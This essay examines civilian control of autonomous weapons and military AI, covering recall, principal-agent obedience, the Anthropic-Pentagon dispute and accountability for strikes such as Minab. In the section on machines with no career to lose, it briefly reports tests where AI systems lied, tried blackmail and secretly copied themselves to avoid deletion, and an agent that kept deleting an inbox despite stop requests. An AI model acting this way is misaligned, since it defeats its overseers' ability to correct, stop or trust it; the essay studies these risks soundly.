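This has happened with people too. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda stayed on the Philippine island of Lubang for 29 years after Japan surrendered, and he and his companions reportedly killed about 30 islanders. Aircraft dropped leaflets announcing the end of the war, but he took them for an enemy trick. He surrendered in 1974, only after his former commander flew in to relieve him of duty. Navies have a similar problem with recall signals. If Tolvia can forge one, it can end the blockade by radio, but if Maren makes its drones' checks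 too strict, they may reject a real one.

What a weapon does when it hears nothing therefore matters a great deal:

| System | What happens if no further order arrives |
| --- | --- |
| American nuclear bombers on alert in the Cold War | They turn back at a set point |
| A ballistic missile in flight | It continues to its target |
| A British missile submarine | The commander may eventually open the prime minister's letter |
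| Perimeter, once someone has turned it on | After nuclear explosions, an officer in a bunker can launch |
| A mine with a timer | It becomes harmless after a set period |

Mines are the oldest weapons that attack without a further order, and governments have long tried to make them stop attacking. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lose control of them. It also requires countries to do their utmost to remove the mines they laid once a war ends. Navies often ignored such rules in both world wars, which is why there are live mines in the Baltic.

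The American mining of Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, in May 1972 shows that a government can control such a weapon quite well, even though the weapon can't reason about politics. President Nixon announced the mining publicly, and the mines didn't become active for three days, so that foreign ships could leave. Many had timers that would later switch them off. The peace agreement of January 1973 required the United States to clear the mines. The Americans suspended the clearance in April to put pressure on North Vietnam, which they accused of breaking the agreement, and resumed it in June.

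Ceasefires also need time to reach the troops. Officers signed the Korean armistice at ten in the morning on 27 July 1953, and it took effect twelve hours later so that orders could be passed down. A ceasefire between automated forces could take effect much sooner if the communication links worked, but a single drone that missed the order could also break it sooner. If Tolvia's software automatically returned the drone's fire, the war could start again before either government knew why.

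For a government to be able to change its mind, its forces need to be able to do at least these things:

- receive a new order, or stop by themselves if nobody renews the old one within a period that the government has chosen;
- tell a genuine order from a forged one;
- abandon an attack that is already under way, or at least tell the government which attacks it can no longer stop;
- stop in one place, or stop attacking one kind of target, while still defending themselves elsewhere;
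- report what they have attacked since they were last in contact, and where any remaining weapons are;
- stop in a way that the enemy can see and verify;
- put up with an isolated shot after a ceasefire long enough for people on both sides to find out who fired it;
- stay safe during a pause, so that ministers don't feel they have to resume fighting before they lose the chance.

Most of these make a force somewhat less effective in battle. An enemy can detect or jam a radio link, and a drone that doesn't return fire after the first shot may be destroyed by the second. Maren's admiral, thinking only of a single night off Sker, might reasonably object to each of them. The cabinet would have to insist on them before the war, because it would be too late to add most of them once Ostrand had made its offer.

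## Who commands the machine: government, armed forces and supplier

An order to stop is useful only if whoever gives it has the right to and the force obeys. In Maren, the cabinet has that right, the admiral runs the flotilla, and a private company may have trained the boats' software. All three can affect what the boats do, and they may want different things.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to change the goals, run a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Subordinates' goals must also fit well enough with the overall goal. By this definition, an admiral can be in control of his drones while the cabinet has lost control of the war. Scholars of civil-military relations have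 mostly studied the fit between goals, because an army strong enough to defend a country is usually strong enough to ignore its government.

### Autonomy in exchange for obedience

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the American political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that politicians let soldiers run military matters by their own professional standards, and that in exchange soldiers stay out of politics and carry out the state's decisions. He called this objective control. Under subjective control, whichever group holds power keeps the army loyal by filling it with its own supporters and ideas. Huntington thought objective control made an army safer and better at fighting, because professional officers come to see obedience as part of their job.

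The bargain depends on officers' beliefs, which politicians can't see. Peter Feaver, another American political scientist, therefore treated the armed forces as an agent, who carries out a task for a principal with some freedom and often knows more than the principal does. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he wrote that officers "work" when they do what civilian leaders want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, for example by exaggerating the difficulty of an option they dislike. He also held that civilians have a right to be wrong, so an admiral who knows better than the cabinet may say so but must then obey.

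In simplified form, Feaver's agent complies when *G* < *d* × *P*, where *G* is the gain from disobeying, *d* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty. Suppose Maren's admiral wants his boats to fire without the two warnings the cabinet requires, because giving warnings endangers his crews. If firing without warning is worth 10 to him, the chance of detection is 50 per cent and the penalty is 40, the expected penalty is 20, so he complies. Huntington's professional ethic lowers *G*, because an officer who believes in obedience gains little from firing early, even if nobody would find out.

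### An agent with no career to lose

For a machine, *P* may well be zero. If so, better detection doesn't deter it, and it complies only when it has nothing to gain by disobeying. That gain can be more of whatever its training made it pursue, such as a higher count of destroyed launchers. A machine's obedience therefore depends mostly on how its developers trained it, much as military obedience in Huntington's account depends on how an army forms its officers.

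Threatening to delete a system as a penalty for disobeying may encourage it to hide its disobedience. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes tests in which AI systems lied, tried to blackmail users and tried to copy themselves secretly to avoid deletion. Punishment can also lead people to hide disobedience, as the false reports by General Lavelle's crews in Vietnam suggest.

People therefore have to prevent disobedience, or stop it before it does harm. Let *q* be the chance that a drone departs from its orders on a given night, *s* the chance that someone stops it in time, and *H* the harm if nobody does. The expected harm is *q* × (1 − *s*) × *H*. Good design lowers *q*, testing helps to estimate it, and monitoring raises *s*. Limits on the drone's ammunition and operating area reduce *H*. Withdrawing the drone removes the risk but also ends its contribution to the blockade.

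After 300 test nights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Twenty drones flying every night for a month make 600 flights, so Maren could have about six failures even if the tests perfectly resembled the war.

Monitoring helps only if the machine responds to commands to stop. CNAS describes how a Meta safety researcher's AI agent deleted her inbox at high speed and kept going despite her requests to stop. Withdrawing a machine from use works, but it can leave a gap in the defences. After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the American military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. A country under heavier missile attack might not have been able to do without it.

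Design can limit a weapon's damage when punishment and recall are both impossible, as two computer worms show. According to CNAS, Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented damage outside its target. The Russian worm NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond Ukraine in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

A government can still punish the people around the machine, such as an admiral who skips the tests or a company that conceals a fault. But the machine may make this harder. If the admiral can blame the software for the missing warnings, his chance of being caught might fall from 50 to 20 per cent. His expected penalty then falls to 8, less than the 10 he gains by disobeying. Maren could counter this by recording who gave the drones which instructions, in a log the admiral can't alter.

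### Lipsky's two alignment problems

Theo Lipsky, who teaches social sciences at the US military academy at West Point, compared controlling armies with controlling AI in an essay for War on the Rocks in autumn 2026. Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟*, a detailed Arabic account of the essay, reports that he describes a double alignment dilemma, in which a country has to keep its armed forces aligned with the state and the AI they use aligned with human goals and values. Lipsky considers this the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the nuclear bomb.

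Lipsky sees armies and AI systems as alike in that both can do society great harm, need some freedom to be useful, and work in ways that outsiders find hard to follow. People also have to judge both largely by how they perform in training. But American officers serve under a constitution that sets out who may decide what. Anthropic guides its model's behaviour with a document called Claude's constitution, which Lipsky objects consists largely of values and principles, without the American constitution's strict rules and division of powers. A model off Sker might have been given the principle that it should avoid needless deaths, but not the rule that only the cabinet may order an attack on the mainland.

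Lipsky offers the Pentagon two ways to deal with this. It could give its AI systems standing instructions that reflect the constitution, the law and military policy. More ambitiously, military experts and AI companies could write a code of conduct for military models and use it in training them. He also proposes an oversight body with a fixed term, so that it doesn't develop permanent interests of its own. This could be either a select committee in Congress or a commission drawn from several parts of government. His precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons development under a civilian commission with congressional oversight.

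The comparison with soldiers understates how thoroughly machines can be tested. Investigators can copy a model, give it the same order a thousand times and change one word at a time to see what affects its response. A model that passes such tests may still fail in an unfamiliar war, but a government can learn more about it beforehand than about most officers, who can't be tested this way.

A more serious difficulty is that if the Pentagon writes a model's instructions, it can also rewrite them. The instructions would then help the government control its forces but do little to keep the government within the constitution. Lipsky recognises that civilian officials might misuse military AI. His oversight body would help prevent this if it could inspect the instructions and Congress had to approve important changes.

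The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. In 1946 the American government controlled nearly all the relevant material and knowledge, whereas private companies now sell AI models around the world and replace them every few months. The civilian commission also lost custody of most of the nuclear stockpile to the armed forces during the 1950s. If the new body has a fixed term, its mandate could run out just as the systems become more dangerous, though Congress could renew it.

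### The supplier as another principal

Unlike the builder of a patrol boat, who has no say in whom the navy fires at, a company that trains a model can make it refuse certain orders, and may soon deliver a new version that refuses others. In Feaver's terms, the company is the model's second principal, alongside the navy. The model can't obey both if the navy orders something the company has forbidden.

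This became a public dispute in the United States in 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* traces it to negotiations over a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted on banning the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon had already called for models without supplier limits in its January strategy, and it replied that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose.

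According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products.

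The armed forces were still relying on Claude at that point. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials asked Claude for targeting advice hours after the blacklisting, as the war with Iran began. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude helped Maven produce roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in that war, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons evidently still allowed extensive use of Claude for decision support.

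Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which concerned designations under different laws and have so far ended differently:

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Judge Rita Lin, federal district court | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's restrictions could make Claude unreliable for military work |

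Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. But she found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no good basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models running in national security systems.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court as saying that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the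 law doesn't count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

The two courts' views of the technology are compatible. A company may be unable to access a model on a classified network, but the training it gave the model still affects what the model refuses, and the next version might refuse more. After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's judgment against the parallel designation remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

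The cases concerned what the government may do to a supplier that insists on its own limits on military AI, and neither court decided who should set those limits.

### Who may limit military use

The government's best argument is about authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A company that can forbid autonomous weapons could also forbid support for a war its managers oppose. Different suppliers might set different limits, and a commander could discover during a battle that his software won't do something the law and his government permit.

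Events in Ukraine show how much power a supplier can have. In a November 2026 episode of ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, the participants discuss how someone in the United States slowed Starshield, a satellite service that runs on SpaceX's network. Ukraine's interceptors could no longer keep up with incoming Russian drones and missiles, and they stopped working. Ukraine's elected leaders lost part of their air defence, and the public couldn't tell who had made the decision. People blamed both the American government and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

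Anthropic's best argument starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse a use of its product, since the buyer can go elsewhere. The company also knows its product's faults better than most buyers do. It says today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. "Any lawful purpose" may also be a weak limit, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon, which wants unrestricted use, would set many of the restrictions itself through its own directive on them.

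The ban on autonomous weapons may have had little practical effect. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an employee of another AI supplier welcomes a similar ban in that company's contract but doubts that a large model in a data centre would ever have flown a killer drone. A drone that must keep working under jamming needs its model on board. If this is right, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mainly about who decides how the model is used. But a large model could pick the drones' targets before launch, so the ban might matter more than this suggests.

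Anthropic stated its limits before the Pentagon relied on Claude for the prohibited uses, so the Pentagon could plan around them or buy another model. Ukraine, by contrast, lost a service it was already using to defend itself. An open limit agreed in advance seems compatible with civilian control, because the government still chooses whether to accept it. A supplier that can change the limits during a war comes closer to sharing command.

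The government's argument is stronger when only one company offers what the armed forces need, because a refusal to sell then amounts to a veto. Lin noted that officials continued to discuss sensitive uses of Anthropic's Mythos model even after the blacklisting. This suggests that buying elsewhere wasn't an entirely satisfactory option. A legislature could set general limits that bind both the armed forces and their suppliers. Until it does, the limits will depend partly on which side has more bargaining power.

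### When the commander carries out the machine's plan

Commanders could also end up taking orders from the machine. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, worry that officers will carry out a machine's brilliant plans without being able to assess them. They compare this with an episode in the American Civil War. In 1863, General Ulysses S. Grant decided to cut his army off from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed his orders, and the city fell.

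Machines have already produced ideas of this kind in games. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that the more original a machine's plan is, the harder it will be for people to understand. The machine may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the plan.

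The US Air Force has begun trying out machine planners. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system assigned to build courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An officer can check whether a machine has correctly identified a boat by sending someone to look, but he can't check a campaign plan that way. In Feaver's terms, his chance of detecting a bad plan may therefore stay low until the plan fails.

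Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) quotes Annett and Giordano, who call AI systems "epistemic actors" because they determine which data matter and which options commanders see. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (2026) that commanders develop their intuition through practice, so deferring to machines may prevent them from acquiring it. Lipsky similarly warns of "cognitive surrender", in which soldiers gradually lose the skills they need to check their systems. He thinks keeping a person in the loop achieves little if that person can't recognise the machine's errors.

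Hill and Blair propose a check borrowed from artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations agree. Several separately developed AI systems would work on the same problem. If the systems agreed on a plan, it would reach the commander; if not, people would investigate why.

Using several systems to catch flaws works better when they make different mistakes. If three models each miss a fatal flaw 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.1 per cent of the time. But suppose they were trained on many of the same texts, and a gap in those texts causes all three to miss the flaw in 5 per cent of cases. The joint failure rate is then at least 5 per cent, which is fifty times the rate for independent errors.

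Hill and Blair's own example also counts against their remedy, because Grant might never have marched on Vicksburg if he had needed his fellow generals to arrive at the same plan independently. A test of consensus can filter out original ideas along with bad ones. Asking the other models to look for flaws in a plan, instead of producing their own, would reduce this problem. A government also often can't take back the first move of a war, whereas an artillery crew can correct its aim after seeing where its first shell lands.

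Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's recommendations. They present this as a problem because war demands speed, but the delay may be worthwhile when leaders are deciding whether to widen a war. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) wants armed forces to consider how well people and machines adapt together, as well as the model's reliability. A fair test of such a team would include whether the people ever reject a plan.

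Even a commander who can't follow the machine's reasoning can ask political questions about its plan. Maren's admiral can ask what the landing would do to Ostrand's ships, how late he could call it off, and whether it would leave Sker in a fit state to hand back.

### The Party and the gun

China's army, the People's Liberation Army, belongs to the Communist Party. Mao Zedong set the principle in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the Party. In Huntington's terms, this is subjective control. Party committees make major decisions within units, political commissars share authority with commanders, and the Party oversees promotions and teaches officers to be loyal.

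These methods were designed for people. The prospect of promotion cannot motivate a machine, and political lessons can reach it only through its training or instructions. The Party therefore has a reason to keep machines away from command. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at China's National Defence University had built an AI commander for simulated campaigns. The AI was confined to the laboratory, which the newspaper linked to the principle that the Party commands the gun.

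The Party also has reasons to want such machines. Chinese military writers use the phrase "five incapables" for officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Software could help such officers, and it could let leaders in Beijing direct distant units more closely. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American scholar Elsa Kania described Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for human thought. As Chinese language models have improved, the army has looked for ways to use them throughout its command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS.

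"Human control" may therefore mean different things in the two countries. The American directive emphasises the judgement of commanders and operators, while the Party may care more that the top leadership's orders reach every unit unchanged. A drone that follows those orders exactly and gives a local officer no discretion might suit the Party. This is an inference from how the Party controls people, since little is public about how its army would use autonomous weapons in war.

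Human soldiers can also refuse an order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the authorities later imprisoned him. Other commanders carried out the order, but his refusal shows why a government that fears its own people might prefer machines.

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that replacing people who can refuse orders with machines could leave control of a whole force at a single point at the top. One hack, one insider planning a coup or one misaligned system might then be enough to take over a decisive share of it. He draws safeguards from nuclear command. Cryptographic checks can ensure that machines act only on genuine orders, and dividing the force can limit how much of it any one person or system can reach. A country can also check the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party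 to approve them or allowing refusals on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Leaders have good reason to authenticate orders and divide up the force, because this protects their control. Torges expects them to resist checks on their own orders, and such checks would usually need their agreement. Maren's parliament could still require its drones to reject any attack inside Maren unless both the cabinet and the speaker of parliament had signed the order. But if Tolvian troops landed on Maren's coast and nobody could find the speaker, the drones would stay on the ground.

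## Who answers for what the machine does

Even if every order carried two signatures, Maren's drones would sometimes kill people nobody meant to kill. After a drone sinks the boat carrying the eleven sailors from Ostrand, their families ask who is to blame. Ostrand's government demands compensation, and members of Maren's parliament ask why the cabinet sent drones into a busy strait. Each wants a different kind of accountability, and Maren could provide one while refusing the others.

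### Four kinds of accountability

| Kind | Who answers, and to whom | For what | What someone has to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal | A person, to a court | A crime that he or she committed, ordered or assisted | The act and a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Command | A commander, to a court or to military superiors | Failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, or neglecting a duty | In court, control over the subordinates, knowledge or good reason to know, and a failure to act; for military discipline, often only neglect |
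| State | A state, to the injured state or an international court | A breach of international law by its forces | That the act was the state's own and broke an obligation |
| Political | Ministers, to parliament and voters | Their orders and policies, and the war itself | Nothing in law; critics only have to persuade |

Command responsibility became prominent in 1945, when an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, without proof that he had ordered them. The modern version in the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes a commander liable if he knew or should have known about his subordinates' crimes and didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to a drone, which can't commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. If Maren's admiral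 hears that a drone is firing on sailors who have surrendered and lets it continue, a prosecutor would probably have to treat the killing as the admiral's own crime.

State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty person. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state answers for all acts by members of its armed forces and owes compensation if they break the rules of war. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy court-martialled nobody. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting that it had broken the law.

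Political accountability doesn't require a breach of law. Maren's parliament could force out the defence minister over a lawful attack that lost the country the use of Ostrand's ports. Legislators and voters can also ask whether the attack served the purpose of the war, which courts rarely consider.

### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

A criminal court has to establish what the accused wanted and what he knew. The officer who launches Maren's drone could be in any of these states of mind:

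- Intention: he wants the Ostrand sailors dead and sends the drone to kill them.
- Knowledge: he doesn't want them dead, but he is practically certain that the attack will kill them.
- Recklessness: he knows there is a substantial risk that the boat is civilian and takes it without good reason.
- Negligence: he doesn't notice the risk, though a careful officer would have.

The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have interpreted knowledge of a result to mean virtual certainty that it will occur. The tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia accepted the lower standard of recklessness for attacks on civilians. Negligence is rarely enough for a war crimes conviction, except when a commander should have known what his subordinates were doing.

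A machine's error often involves none of the first three. Suppose glare on the water makes the drone's software mistake a hospital boat for a supply boat. The programmers wanted it to tell the two apart, and the officer believed it could. If they all had good reason to trust the software, none of them was even negligent.

A known error rate complicates the question of a commander's guilt. Suppose tests show that one attack in 100 hits the wrong boat, and an admiral plans 200 attacks. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The admiral can then be fairly sure that the campaign will kill the wrong people and still be 99 per cent confident about each attack. Courts usually judge attacks one at a time, so his expectation about the whole campaign wouldn't make him guilty of knowingly attacking civilians. Whether he was reckless would depend on what he hoped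 to gain and whether he had refused an easy precaution.

Armies faced the question of who answers for mistaken killings long before they had autonomous weapons. In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that none of them had known they were attacking a hospital.

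### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm because no one intended or could foresee what the machine did. He started from the common view that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can control it. If a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap, and he didn't expect it to give them up.

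Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft under the direction of an AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a killing only if that person controlled it or could have foreseen it.
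2. The programmers did neither. They told the air force that the machine might choose unexpectedly, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander did neither. He sent the aircraft against lawful targets, and the machine chose others for reasons of its own.
4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.
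5. So nobody can fairly take the blame.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the people killed in it.
7. So armed forces shouldn't use such machines.

A machine that could suffer might make premise 4 false, but a navy would then have less reason to send it in place of a sailor. Premises 2 and 3 apply only to a machine that is hard to predict. Maren's drone uses a stored description of a supply boat, and the Ostrand boat matched it. The officer who wrote the description can explain exactly why the drone fired, so Sparrow's argument hardly applies to him. The argument applies better to a language-model agent that reinterprets its orders during the night.

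A death can be no one's fault without raising a problem of responsibility. If a freak wave throws a shell off course, people call it an accident and don't look for a culprit. Sparrow's case is disturbing because the machine does something a person would deserve punishment for.

### Replies to the argument

A commander who uses a weapon he can't predict has chosen to take a risk with other people's lives. In civil law, this can be enough to make someone liable. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that a person needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will come about. There are public cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible damage, so anyone who deploys one ought to know that this can happen. The agent's unpredictability is then part of the foreseeable risk and can't serve as an excuse. Blycha and colleagues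 also cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

This is a strong reply to premise 3. It also implies that the gap should shrink with experience, because an admiral who launches the same drone after one unexplained attack knows more than he did the first time. But civil courts mostly decide who should pay, and a duty to pay can rest on what someone ought to have known, while a murder conviction can't. On this reply, the commander is also guilty of taking a risk, which is a lesser wrong than bombing people who have surrendered. If he tested the machine well and had good reason to use it, he may have done nothing wrong, and Sparrow's question about who answers for the dead remains.

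Another common reply is that soldiers are also only partly predictable. An officer can't know which recruits will panic or commit a crime, and nobody concludes that armies shouldn't have them, so unpredictability alone doesn't make it wrong to send a soldier or a machine into battle. However, a soldier who shoots a prisoner can go to prison for it, while his officer answers for training and supervising him. If a drone takes the soldier's place, only the officer's share of the blame is left. In practice, this loss of accountability may be smaller than it sounds, since armies punish few soldiers for killing civilians by mistake.

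The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior person could fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Maren's defence minister might sign such a promise before the drones leave port, which would give her a strong personal reason to ask about the tests. But a court couldn't fairly imprison her for murder just because she had signed a form, so the promise would better justify a resignation than a criminal punishment. A government could also get a junior officer to sign. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which he had little control.

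A state can be responsible without any person being to blame, but only if it broke the law. The duty to take feasible precautions doesn't require an attacker to avoid every mistake. If Maren's navy tested the drone carefully and glare on the water still caused a mistake, Maren could argue that it broke no rule and owes the families nothing.

In *War Torts* (2016), the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a serious violation of the law of war, the state that used it should be liable in tort, whether or not anyone was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong for which whoever caused the harm has to compensate the victim. Crootof observed that modern tort law developed partly in response to industrial machinery, which had injured many people without anyone committing a crime. Under her proposal, criminal law would still deal with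 people who misuse autonomous weapons on purpose.

The proposal would give the sailors' families a claim without requiring them to examine the software. It would also give Maren's government a reason to test. If the government had to pay 5 million for each wrongful attack, and better testing would prevent four of them, the testing would save money as long as it cost less than 20 million.

Strict liability has weaknesses too. A rich country could pay compensation without changing its conduct. A powerful one could refuse to pay, since no international court can collect the money by force. American courts would rarely help, because the law that lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence excludes the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime. Compensation also can't fully replace blame. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven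 Systems For The Military* that accountability has long served to deter harmful acts. An officer whose government pays the compensation may have little reason to change.

Together, the replies leave no one criminally to blame for some killings by very unpredictable machines, but they do identify who should pay and who should explain the decision to use the machine. A government may not actually do either.

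### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its account of the Pentagon's internal investigation comes from unnamed officials who were directly involved. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, and the United States hasn't confirmed a figure.

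The building was almost certainly a school. The land had once been part of a military compound, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

The evidence that American forces hit the school is also strong. Within a week of the strike, an initial US military investigation found that they were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Independent experts working for the UN Human Rights Council reached the same conclusion in September. They found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

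#### What part did AI play?

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the American military had never corrected its classification of the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven, and the software included it in the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to work on target lists from several hours to a few minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said Palantir has since added a function that re-checks the intelligence behind each target.

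People also missed chances to prevent the strike. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and the Central Command team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. A review was routine but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the mistake.

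If this account is right, Minab isn't an example of Matthias's gap. Maven recommended a target, but people launched the missiles, and people could have foreseen every failure in the account. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute a little to a bad outcome that each can blame someone else.

Reports disagree about the error behind the strike, which matters for individual blame. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN experts said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it. The Pentagon's investigators emphasise an outdated database entry. Both could be true, but a mistaken report about a commander would involve different people from an entry that nobody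 had updated for years. *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), published by Truthout, an outlet critical of the war, relays a more serious claim from CNN that American commanders bypassed warnings about outdated targeting data.

#### Was it reckless?

The UN experts concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In their view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and was "acting recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen". That finding concerns a state's conduct, but to convict a person, a prosecutor would have to show that a specific individual knew of the risk. If CNN's report is correct, a commander who set the warnings aside might fit that description, while an officer who never saw them probably wouldn't.

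Trust in software can protect people from blame. An officer who approves a strike knowing that nobody has checked how old the intelligence is may be reckless. If he believes that Maven has checked it, he is at most negligent, and negligence is rarely a war crime. The more checks people wrongly believe a machine performs, the fewer of those people a court could convict. Armed forces could prevent this fairly easily by telling staff in writing which checks the software performs and naming the person who has to do the rest.

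#### Who has answered so far

The UN experts can't bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council, where Washington has a veto, referred the case. Even then, recklessness might not be enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. The American government has apparently not charged anyone. It hasn't publicly accepted state responsibility, and the White House and State Department rejected the UN findings.

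In March Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, though the Pentagon still described it as ongoing.

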